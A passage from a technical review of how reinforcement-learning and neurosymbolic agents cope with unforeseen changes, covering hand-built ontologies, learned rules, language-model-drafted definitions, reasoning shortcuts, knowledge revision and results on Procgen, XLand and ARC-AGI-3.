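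The method generalises only to more objects of known types. If a task suddenly requires a screwdriver, the agent can adapt only after someone demonstrates its use and extends the graph. The method also assumes that the graph is complete and free of errors, so the figure of five demonstrations may understate the human effort. For a kitchen task, finding the symbolic model took about a day of computing.

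### A map that grows during the task

An agent can also start with almost no model and fill it in as it acts, rather than getting the model in advance from demonstrations. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) divides navigation between a symbolic planner, which chooses the next cell on a map, and a neural policy, trained in an empty space, which moves the body to that cell. At first the planner treats every cell as free. When the policy fails to reach one, the planner marks it as blocked and computes a new route with D*, an algorithm for replanning on a changing map.

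The comparison method, RGL, uses the same neural policy but explores the whole maze before it plans. The table gives the average number of steps over 50 pairs of starting points and goals.

| | Four rooms | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goal, RGL | 2,080 | 10,412 | 17,456 |
| First goal, growing map | 65 | 148 | 209 |
| Later goals, RGL after full training | 40 | 48 | 70 |
| Later goals, growing map after 75 goals | 31 | 40 | 58 |

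With the growing map, the agent reached its first goal in 32 to 84 times fewer steps, mainly because it did not explore parts of the maze it had no reason to visit. The method also worked for a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, where it needed about 1,500 steps, compared with about 10,000 for full exploration.

General knowledge about mazes can reduce the number of steps further. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one wall crosses the room and that it has one opening. Finding a piece of the wall then rules out walls everywhere else. D* cannot use a fact like this, so Panda and colleagues developed a planner that keeps a set $W$ of all the worlds that are still possible. Each move $a$ from a cell $v$ divides them into the worlds $W^+$, in which the next cell $v'$ is free, and the worlds $W^-$, in which it is blocked. The expected remaining cost after the attempt is

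$$C(v,a,W) = \frac{|W^+|\,C(v',W^+) + |W^-|\,C(v,W^-)}{|W|}$$

The cell might be free in two of ten possible worlds, leaving 5 steps to go, and blocked in the other eight, leaving 15. The expected number of remaining steps is then (2 × 5 + 8 × 15)/10 = 13. The planner adds the steps for the move itself and picks the action with the lowest total.

With 80 possible worlds, each with one horizontal wall, this planner needed about 16% fewer steps than D*. When the wall could be horizontal or vertical, the saving shrank to 2%. When the agent knew it was in one of three specific mazes, the average fell from 88 steps to 46. More precise knowledge helps more, provided the real world is among those the agent considers possible.

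Panda and colleagues tested unknown mazes that did not change while the agent was in them. A new wall would probably cause little trouble, because the agent would run into it and replan. If an old wall disappeared, the map would still show it, and the planner would keep avoiding it.

### Changes that leave the old plan working

The missing wall points to a weakness of all methods that respond only to failures. When a change makes a better plan possible without breaking the old one, every prediction along the old route still comes true, so RAPid-Learn would never respond. For example, the city might shorten the yellow light at a junction so that switching takes less time. The old timing would still work, so nothing would prompt the controller to look for a better one.

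WorldCloner's test with harmless lava was of this type. DreamerV2 kept to its safe path for 2.5 million steps, and because it never touched the lava, its model continued to predict that the lava was dangerous. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut only because their policies were still somewhat random, and they took more than 25,000 steps to begin to react. WorldCloner's rules could not help until the agent had stepped on the lava by chance.

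The larger architecture does better when the opportunity is visible. If a new character appears, the agent spends a limited time interacting with it before planning. If the character gives it a free pogo stick, the agent records a new action that it can use in later plans. But if a familiar character changes in a way the agent can notice only by approaching it, the agent may never discover the change. In one test, a rival became willing to trade but otherwise behaved as usual, and the module that monitors other characters never detected the change.

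Agents can detect some changes but not recover from them. Goel and colleagues state that their agent cannot handle new concepts or categories in its ontology, and that it cannot detect anything its sensors do not register, such as sound. They also warn that if an agent cannot undo its actions, its experiments may make the goal unreachable. RAPid-Learn's practice attempts all begin in a fresh copy of the game, but a real factory cannot be reset this way.

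An agent could look for opportunities by occasionally testing what its model rules out. Suppose checking a blocked route takes 20 steps, and an open route would save 10 steps on each of the next 100 trips. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the route has opened is above 2%. Testing a wall in a maze wastes only those steps if the wall is still there, but testing lava could destroy the robot, so the agent would first need other evidence, such as a sensor reading or a report from someone else.

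## Building the ontology, connecting it to sensors and correcting it

An agent's knowledge can become wrong when the world changes, as when a blocked route reopens, or it can be wrong or incomplete from the start. All the designs so far need a source of suitable classes and rules, perception that assigns things to the right classes, and a way to repair mistakes.

### Ontologies from experts and public sources

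Ghanadbashi built the thesis's ontologies by hand in Protégé, an open-source editor, using the NeOn method. In NeOn, engineers first interview experts and users about the ontology's purpose, then design the ontology, write it and divide it into linked modules, and finally evaluate it. They are encouraged to reuse existing work. The junction ontology, for example, extends an earlier traffic ontology with concepts such as a vehicle's type, position and length.

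The main advantage of this approach is that experts can include exactly the distinctions a task needs, along with rules for events too rare to appear in training. But OntoDeM needs importance weights as well as classes and rules, and these weights can vary with the time of day. An emergency vehicle, for example, might get the highest weight at rush hour. If a vehicle has three properties with four possible values each, an engineer has to choose 12 weights, or 48 if the weights differ between four parts of the day.

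Ghanadbashi acknowledges that this work takes a lot of time and expertise, that domain experts can be hard to find, and that there may be no clear criteria for judging the result. The ontology also needs continual updating. If a constraint is missing, an action mask lets impossible actions through, and if a priority rule is out of date, the agent favours the wrong actions. Unforeseen events are a particular problem because a hand-written ontology is most likely to be out of date where the world has just changed.

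Public knowledge graphs save much of the work of writing an ontology and cover far more things than one team could. But their matches can be wrong, as many of DBpedia's were in the household games. Someone also still has to add most of the rules, such as that ambulances go first at a junction.

### Rules from the agent's own failures

An agent can also write some of its own rules. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2023), in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, present RDQ, a deep Q-network that learns rules from its deaths in simple games. A program describes nearby objects by their direction and distance from the player. Whenever an action kills the player at once, the agent stores the action with this description. It ignores combinations it has stored fewer than ten times, and passes the rest to Popper, an inductive logic programming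 system, which looks for rules that explain them. A typical result, slightly simplified, is:

```
close(player, car), north(player, car) -> not action(up)
```

If the network chooses a forbidden action, the agent replaces it with a random permitted one. It also trains the network towards a version of its own policy in which forbidden actions have zero probability, so that the network gradually learns to avoid them without the rules. (The published formula for this version divides the freed probability by the number of forbidden actions. It should divide by the number of permitted ones, as the accompanying text implies, or the probabilities will not always add up to 1.)

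Nikonova and colleagues compared RDQ with a plain DQN and with PPO. In Crossroad, where the player crosses several lanes of traffic, they changed the speeds and directions of the cars after training. RDQ's score fell only slightly and soon recovered, while the other two agents' scores fell sharply in most cases and did not recover within 1,000 episodes. RDQ also did best in FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, when the holes moved or the start and goal changed places. On new levels of Super Mario Bros., RDQ's score fell too, but it learned each level faster than the other agents.

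Crossroad and FrozenLake suit this method well because the dangers stayed the same. Walking into a car is fatal at any speed, and falling into a hole is fatal anywhere on the map. In Super Mario Bros, the networks learned from screen images, but RDQ also received a list of nearby objects, so part of its advantage there may come from this extra information.

Learning from failures saves experts the work of writing rules, but someone still has to provide labelled objects and a vocabulary of spatial relations. The agent has to die at least ten times in the same way before it can learn a rule, which is acceptable in a game but not at a real junction. It learns only from deaths that immediately follow a move, so it would not learn to avoid a move that traps the player three steps later.

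### From a camera image to an ambulance

Whatever its source, a rule is useful only if the agent can tell when it applies. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, and a camera system recognises 95% of ambulances but also labels 1% of other vehicles as ambulances. Among 100,000 vehicles, it correctly labels 95 ambulances and mislabels 999 other vehicles. The agent therefore applies the ambulance rule wrongly more than ten times for every correct use, and five ambulances get no priority.

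OntoDeM's Semantic Sensor Network ontology describes measurements but cannot recognise an ambulance in an image. Simulations can skip this recognition step because the simulator already has every vehicle's type. The sensor errors in Ghanadbashi's traffic tests affected waiting times, not vehicle types.

A truly new object may have no label. For example, adding a triple for motorcycle ambulances to the ontology has no effect until the image classifier can tell them from ordinary motorcycles, which may take many example images.

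### Definitions drafted by language models

Language models can draft rules and definitions far faster than experts can. In OntoAct, a program checks such drafts before the agent uses them. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) tested a reinforcement-learning agent both when it used such drafts directly and when it could revise them.

The tests used three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a child at the top of the screen. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues six divers before its oxygen runs out. In Skiing, the player steers between pairs of flags. Language models wrote rules for the agents, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". To apply a rule like this, the agent needs a function that takes the relative positions of two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how true it is that one is left of the other.

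The right function depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, the submarine's height makes no difference. In Skiing, the player has to start turning before reaching the flags, so the relation has to apply some way uphill of them.

Shindo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 write these functions as short programs. In GRAIL, each relation instead has a small neural network, which learns from reward but also from the language model's draft. At every update, the program compares the network's output with the draft at a grid of 49 by 49 relative positions and penalises the difference. The total loss is

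$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \Big(1 - \kappa\,\frac{t}{T}\Big)\,c\,L_{\text{align}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $L_{\text{align}}$ the difference from the draft, $c$ the strength of the penalty and $t/T$ the fraction of training completed. With $\kappa = 1$, the penalty fades to zero by the end, so the draft serves as a starting point that the agent can correct.

The table gives scores averaged over three runs in simplified, enemy-free versions of two games. For GRAIL, the experimenters tried several values of $c$ and reported the best result.

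| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, fixed | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude, fixed | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's drafts | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude's drafts | 3,625 | 981 |
| None (purely learned agent, PPO) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, the fixed drafts earned less than a third of the experts' score. Claude's definition of "left of" covered almost the full height of the screen, so the platforms made little difference to it, while GPT-4o's covered too narrow a vertical band. Reward alone did little better, but combining the drafts with reward almost matched the experts' score. In Seaquest, though, the agent could learn good definitions from reward alone. In Skiing, learned definitions scored higher than Claude's fixed ones (−5,021 against −5,388) but lower than GPT-4o's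 (−5,253 against −5,171).

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are far behind today's best models, so newer models may well write better drafts. Still, the definitions were the weak point rather than the rules, since GRAIL did well with rules written by language models. In Kangaroo, GRAIL's agents improved as their definitions moved away from the drafts.

Shindo and colleagues then fixed the learned definitions, brought back the enemies and trained a neural policy to share control with the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's drafts earned the highest score, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions earned the highest score, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o's drafts did so about once per episode. Neither set of definitions was better on both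 measures, because an agent could earn many small rewards, for example by defeating enemies, without completing the main task.

GRAIL learns only relations, and the list of relations is fixed in advance. It reads the names and positions of objects such as ladders, divers and flags from the game's memory. Some of the relations it learned were wrong. "Left of the ladder" sometimes became true near a ladder on another platform. "On the ladder" was biased towards the top platform even for lower ladders, probably because reaching the top earned a large reward.

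### Right actions from wrong concepts

Errors like these can persist because the reward depends on the agent's actions, not on its concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem under the name "reasoning shortcuts". A system takes a reasoning shortcut when it reaches correct outputs that follow its rules by connecting the symbols to the wrong things.

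One example is a self-driving car that has to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network detects the two concepts, and a rule then determines the action. Training corrects only the action, so the network can learn to report "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and the car will still stop whenever it should. But if an ambulance uses the same network with a new rule that says to go in an emergency unless there is a pedestrian, it will fail to stop for pedestrians in an emergency, because the network never reports "pedestrian".

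| On the road | Shortcut network reports | Normal rule | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

The network's mistake has no effect on the car's actions under the normal rule, but it makes the ambulance drive at pedestrians under the emergency rule. More data of the same kind would not have prevented this, because the shortcut would still get every action right on a training set that contained every combination of pedestrians and lights, all correctly labelled.

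Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Assume that training covers every combination of concepts and that the network can learn any mapping from true combinations to reported ones. If $M_y$ combinations lead to action $y$, the number of mappings that always give the correct action is

$$\prod_y M_y^{M_y}$$

In the example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", which gives $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$ mappings. Only one is correct, so there are 26 shortcuts.

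Perfect accuracy guarantees correct concepts only under strict conditions. The concepts must contain everything needed to determine the action, each image must have one correct combination of concepts, and each combination must lead to one action. The system must also get no advantage from spreading probability over combinations that lead to different actions, a condition that systems based on probabilistic logic meet. If there are also no shortcuts, meaning wrong ways of assigning concepts that still produce the right actions, any system that fits unlimited data perfectly has learned the right concepts.

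The remedies are meant to reduce that number. If people label the pedestrians in all the training images, only four of the 27 mappings remain. Training the same network on both the normal and the emergency rule also leaves four. One of the four is correct, and the other three are shortcuts that misjudge the light only when there is also a pedestrian, which does no harm under either rule. Using two separate networks, one given only the crossing and the other only the signal, leaves just the correct mapping.

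Other remedies compare new images with a few labelled examples, discourage overconfidence, or require the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the image. An engineer can also train several networks that all give correct actions and check where their concepts differ. If one network outputs "pedestrian" where another outputs "red light", neither concept is reliable yet. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that doesn't require substantial labelling.

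Most of this theory concerns systems that learn from correct answers. A reinforcement-learning agent usually gets less information, because a reward doesn't show which action would have been best and may come many steps later. Shortcuts are therefore likely to be at least as common in such agents.

### When facts contradict each other

An agent's sources may disagree even when its concepts are well grounded. Suppose a camera classifies v17 as a truck, a radio message identifies it as an ambulance, and the ontology doesn't allow a vehicle to be both. In standard logic, any statement follows from this contradiction. Since v17 is an ambulance, either v17 is an ambulance or all lights should be green. But v17 is a truck and therefore not an ambulance, so all lights should be green. The same argument would prove that all lights should be red. An OWL reasoner usually reports that the knowledge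 base is inconsistent, and its other answers are useless until someone repairs the error. A simple rule program may not detect the contradiction and may apply the rules for both trucks and ambulances.

Defeasible rules, which other rules can override, limit the damage. For example, an engineer could rank radio messages above camera labels. The agent would then treat v17 as an ambulance and withdraw the conclusion that it is a truck, leaving the rest of the knowledge base unchanged. But someone has to choose the ranking, and it may be wrong in some cases, such as when the radio is faulty.

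Probabilities let the agent weigh the evidence instead. Assume again that one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance. Suppose 95% of ambulances send the radio message and one in 10,000 other vehicles sends it by mistake, while the camera labels 5% of ambulances and 10% of other vehicles as trucks. If the errors are independent, the odds that v17 is an ambulance are

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.95}{0.0001} \times \frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 4.8$$

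or a probability of about 83%. The controller can then compare the expected cost of delaying an ambulance with that of an unnecessary switch.

Rules can use such probabilities directly. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the network gives a 90% probability of a red light and a 20% probability of a pedestrian. If the car must stop for either one and the two are independent, the probability that it must stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Fuzzy logic also uses numbers between 0 and 1, but it treats them as degrees of truth, and it can give equivalent statements different values. If "and" means multiplication and "the light is red" has a value of 0.9, then "the light is red and the light is red" has a value of 0.81.

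Probabilities don't help if the agent is certain of two contradictory facts, because then every state of the world has probability zero. They also don't remove reasoning shortcuts, since a network can be 99% confident in the wrong concept.

### Finding and deleting a false fact

Weighing contradictory evidence does not correct the knowledge base itself. To avoid contradictions between old and new experience, Nikonova and colleagues have RDQ clear its stored failures when an episode's total reward falls below a threshold, on the assumption that something has changed. This also discards experience that is still valid, such as records of collisions with cars that are as dangerous as before. They suggest that updating only the invalid rules would be better.

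Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko described a more selective method in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (2016). Their agent collects flags in a maze and earns 100 points for each flag it has when it reaches the exit. It also receives a plan that lists which flags to collect and in what order, and potential-based shaping rewards it for progress along the plan.

The experimenters added nonexistent flags to the plan. In one example, the maze contains only flag A, but the plan sends the agent to room C for flag C first. The agent has flag C in seven of the plan's ten stages, so it can never reach those stages. It gets a bonus for entering room C, but no guidance after that, even towards flag A.

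To find such errors, the agent divides the number of episodes in which it collected a flag by the number in which it failed to. A ratio below 0.3 may mean that the flag doesn't exist or that the agent hasn't learned to reach it yet. To find out which, the agent searches the room the next time it enters, trying every action in every square. If it finds the flag, it resets the count. If not, it deletes the flag from its knowledge base and makes a new plan. It does not update its policy during the search, so that the random-looking movements do not affect what it learns.

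Efthymiadis and colleagues ran each test ten times for 50,000 episodes. With one, two or three false flags, the agent without revision performed worse than an agent whose plan was correct throughout. The revising agent matched that agent's performance after a few hundred episodes. Further tests with up to eight false flags had similar results. The false flags hurt performance even though potential-based shaping cannot change the optimal policy. Shaping can still make that policy much harder to find, and the agent without revision had not found it by the end of the test.

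The study did not include an agent without any plan, so it does not show whether a false plan was worse than no plan. Efthymiadis and colleagues cite earlier work by Grześ and Kudenko in which a false plan was sometimes worse.

The errors in this test were also easy to repair because the agent could delete one flag without changing anything else. By contrast, deleting the statement that ambulances are emergency vehicles would affect every rule that depends on it. The search required a simulation where the agent could jump back to squares with untried actions, and an environment where nothing else changed. Efthymiadis and colleagues left the handling of missing facts and misordered steps to future work.

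### Adding a concept the agent did not know existed

Deleting false facts does not help an agent whose knowledge base lacks the concept it needs. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley and has learned which seeds and fertiliser work best. One year much of the crop is deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no concept of fungus and did not know that it could apply fungicide, so planting more barley was unlikely to reveal either.

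The agent represents its problem as a decision network, which records what it can do, what else can vary, which things affect which, and how outcomes translate into reward. When an expert mentions a new concept, the agent adds it to the network and considers how it might affect everything else. It gives each possible new influence a low prior probability, here 0.1, and otherwise preserves its earlier beliefs. Suppose it was 80% sure that yield depends only on fertiliser, and 20% sure that it depends on both fertiliser and rain. After it learns about fungus, its beliefs become:

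| Yield depends on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Fertiliser and rain | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Fertiliser and fungus | – | 0.08 |
| Fertiliser, rain and fungus | – | 0.02 |

The agent then adjusts these numbers using data from further harvests. It cannot check which earlier crops had the fungus, so it discards the records of those crops. It keeps the probabilities it had estimated from those records and gives them the weight of 20 observations. If it cannot work out what a new concept affects, it asks the expert.

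In the method of Innes and colleagues, the network must never contain a contradiction, because any action could then count as optimal, and it must allow for everything the agent has observed. Within those limits, the agent prefers simple networks and small changes, but gives up these preferences if the evidence requires it.

The experiments used ten randomly generated problems with 21 yes-or-no variables each. Most agents began with only two of the variables and learned from 3,000 trials and expert messages. The table shows how much less average reward per decision each agent's final policy earned than the best possible policy. It covers the problems on which the standard revising agent did best and worst.

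| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises its concepts | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Revises them | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Revises them, but drops earlier estimates | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Revises them, without preferring simple networks | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The agent that never revised its concepts scored 1.77 fewer points per decision on the best problem, and 3.02 fewer on the worst, than an agent that knew every variable from the start. Revising concepts reduced these gaps by 85% and 69% respectively. Both defeasible preferences helped, though some runs without the preference for simple networks crashed early, which may partly explain their poor results.

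Revision did much less for the total reward during learning. On the best problem, the revising agent earned only 0.7% more in total than the agent that never revised, partly because each message from the expert used up one of the 3,000 opportunities to act. When the expert intervened more readily, the total fell by 30% and the final policy was slightly worse.

The method also assumes that the expert knows the entire problem and always gives truthful, relevant advice, and that the agent's initial list of variables may be incomplete but is never wrong. Each problem consists of a single decision followed by its reward, so the agent doesn't have to learn long sequences of actions. For the street parade, the agent would need a person to explain what a parade is and how it affects traffic, and it would still have to learn from experience how to set the lights.

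## How far learning alone generalises

Agents with explicit knowledge depend on people to write concepts, label images or, as with the barley fungus, explain something new. A purely learned agent needs none of this, but its designers still have to prepare it for unforeseen events. They can train it in many varied environments, train it to adapt within an episode, or start from a pretrained language or vision model, which has learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text and images.

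### Training on many versions of a task

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety an agent needs to generalise. Their benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level with a new layout and object positions. They trained agents with PPO on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on new levels. Agents with small training sets did much better on familiar levels than on new ones, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so the improvement came from variety, not extra practice.

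Another test used a fixed sequence of levels, so that an agent reached the second level only by completing the first. The agents learned to play the first several levels well. But when the levels came in random order, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Larger networks learned faster and generalised better, while a small network of the kind often used for Atari games hardly learned at all.

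A junction controller could train in the same way on thousands of simulated days with different queues, lane closures and broken detectors. It would then probably cope with a new closure. But if the program that generates the days never includes a street parade, the controller won't train on one, however many days it simulates. The engineer therefore has to foresee kinds of event, much as the author of an ontology does, but needs to know less about each one. To simulate an ambulance, the engineer describes how it moves and sets a reward that gives weight to its time, and the agent can work out the right response by itself.

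### What agents learn from a single version

Most Atari agents are trained and tested in the same unchanged game, which can hide what they have learned. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and colleagues changed the games after training by overwriting values in their memory, producing more than 200 variations, most of which make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

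An agent trained to play Pong can fail when the game is made easier. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can play very well by judging the ball's height from the paddle. In one variation, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which should make the game easier, but an agent that relies on the paddle misjudges where the ball is.

About 130 people played one of 15 games and then a variation of it. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation has a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse.

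Object-based agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour therefore hardly affected them, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots, which use decision trees, did best. Their performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, and by about 20% overall across a wider set of variations, the smallest overall drop of any agent. Symbols helped these agents ignore irrelevant details of the image but did not ensure that they attended to the right object, because a decision tree can rely on the opponent's paddle just as a neural network can.

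The comparison somewhat favoured people. The experimenters chose variations in which most agents did worse and in which they expected people to do no worse. People also had 15 minutes with each variation and could learn as they played, while the agents could not. Each agent had trained on only one version of its game, which the Procgen results suggest is a poor way to produce general skills. The study is therefore strong evidence against narrow training but weaker evidence against learning in general.

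### Learning to adapt within an episode

Varied training can also teach an agent how to learn. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried this on a very large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world called XLand, which has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has its own terrain, goal and rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent can't always see the rules, so it may have to discover them.

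During training, AdA had up to six trials at each task. The world reset between trials while the agent kept its memory. Reward in later trials therefore depended on what the agent had found out in earlier ones, so training favoured policies that experiment first and then use the results. After training, the network's weights no longer change, so the agent adapts only through its memory of what has happened so far.

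AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Its score improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks that were not in the pool. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. A trial lasts at most 40 seconds, or 300 steps, so three trials take at most 900. RAPid-Learn needed between 1,300 and 37,300 steps to recover, but its tasks were different from AdA's and it had far less preparation.

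Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, especially if they had large networks. Choosing tasks at the limit of the agent's current ability instead of at random also helped. Even so, people could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one of them, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which people find obvious but which is extremely rare in XLand, even in a pool of 25 billion tasks.

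### Everyday knowledge without a reasoner

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Texts about ambulances mention sirens, hospitals and drivers pulling over, so a network that predicts these texts well must represent that ambulances are urgent. Suppose an agent tells such a model that an ambulance is waiting at a red light on the junction's north road while five cars cross from the east, and asks it to choose between Keep and Switch. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and "Switch" should get a much higher probability than "Keep".

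In effect, the model treated the ambulance as an emergency vehicle and applied a rule of thumb about such vehicles, without consulting a class hierarchy or deriving its answer from an explicit rule. The word vectors in Wordcraft supplied similar loose associations. A language model goes further because it processes the whole description, so a single word such as "rotten" can change its answer.

A language model has broad knowledge of the areas that a hand-written ontology tends to cover thinly. It may respond sensibly to a motorcycle ambulance given only the name, and its training text contains many accounts of street parades and their effects on traffic. Models also trained on images can often recognise such things in a picture, which reduces the work of grounding.

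### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Everyday knowledge is less useful when the rules are entirely new. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* introduced 135 games to test this situation. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and allows at most seven kinds of action. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as persistent objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at the first attempt. It publishes 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 hidden.

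The score compares the number of actions a player takes, $a$, with the number that a typical successful person needed, $h$. For each completed level it is roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for players who beat the human figure. Twice as many actions as a person earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. Exploration counts as well as execution, so the score measures how quickly a player adapts.

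When the benchmark appeared, every leading model scored below 1%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results, from December. The table shows scores on hidden games.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that retains reasoning |
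|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only what it writes down. The other set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to the surrounding software, or harness. The harness clearly matters a great deal, but much of the credit also belongs to the model, because the harness contains no knowledge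 of the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out.

In March, the foundation argued that the reasoning of such models is tied to knowledge of particular domains. The later scores make this claim hard to defend, at least for small puzzle games. However, the developers may have trained their models on many games like those in ARC-AGI-3, in which case the scores would partly reflect that varied training. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which use puzzles on coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in the grid into the benchmark's colours without being told which number stood for which colour.

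Results in a different format make it less likely that this explanation is complete. DiG-bench, from August 2026, consists of text games that represent the state as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. The player has to discover the rules and has only a few lives. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games without special tools. It won 11 with medium reasoning effort, 16 with high and 19 with maximum.

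Neither benchmark is much like a real junction. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. The games also pause while the model computes its next action, and a failed experiment wastes only a few moves. A junction controller has to respond in time for an approaching ambulance, and it can't experiment with conflicting green lights.

### Rules that a model writes for itself

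ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra often described a game's mechanics as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand to track the state. In these cases, a learned network produced the kind of explicit knowledge that OntoDeM gets from an engineer. Strictly speaking, an agent that uses such rules is no longer purely learned, but nobody had to foresee the situation.

Schema, the system of Zeng and colleagues, organises this process. A language model writes a program $P$ that predicts the next observation from the current observation $o_i$, the action $a_i$ and a record $z_i$ of earlier events. The system then replays everything that has happened so far and checks that

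$$P(z_i, o_i, a_i) = o_{i+1} \quad \text{for every past step } i$$

It reports any mismatches, and the model revises the program. The model can also search for a plan inside the program without using moves in the game. When it carries out the plan, the system stops it at the first wrong prediction.

On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, this raised the score of Claude Fable 5 from 58.7% with ordinary coding tools to 99.2%. Scores on public games need caution, because they are easier and developers can fit their tools to them. The foundation gives an example in which a purpose-built harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Removing parts of Schema is more informative. Zeng and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games:

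| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past steps | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check of predictions during play | 52.4% |

In one game, the player must refuel at stations that work only once. Without the check during play, the model treated them as reusable, perhaps because real ones are. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Everyday knowledge can cause errors in a model, just as an overly broad class can in an ontology, and comparing predictions with results helps in both cases.

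Explicit rules may matter less as models improve, since GPT-6 Astra, without Schema, came close to a perfect score on the hidden games. Explicit rules still helped the model in DiG-bench. At medium effort, it won 19 games with Schema and 11 without, and lost 34 lives instead of 96. At maximum effort, it won all 21 games with Schema and 19 without.

### Guarantees, inspection and cost

If the ambulance rule is in a knowledge base and its conditions hold, a reasoner draws the conclusion every time, whereas a language model only makes the right answer likely. As with soft guidance, an error rate of one in a thousand would still mean about 17 mistakes a day at a junction. More thorough testing gives a better estimate of the error rate but does not rule out mistakes in untested situations. Schema's check has the same limit, because a program can fit every past step and still be wrong about the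 next one.

A language model's knowledge is also hard to inspect. If an agent wrongly gives priority to ice-cream vans, an engineer with an ontology can look for the responsible rule and delete it. In a language model, the same mistake is spread over billions of weights. The engineer can add an instruction or retrain the model, but can't be sure what else will change. The model's own explanation may not help, because it need not match the computation that produced the answer. The set-up that raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 99.9% retains reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read.

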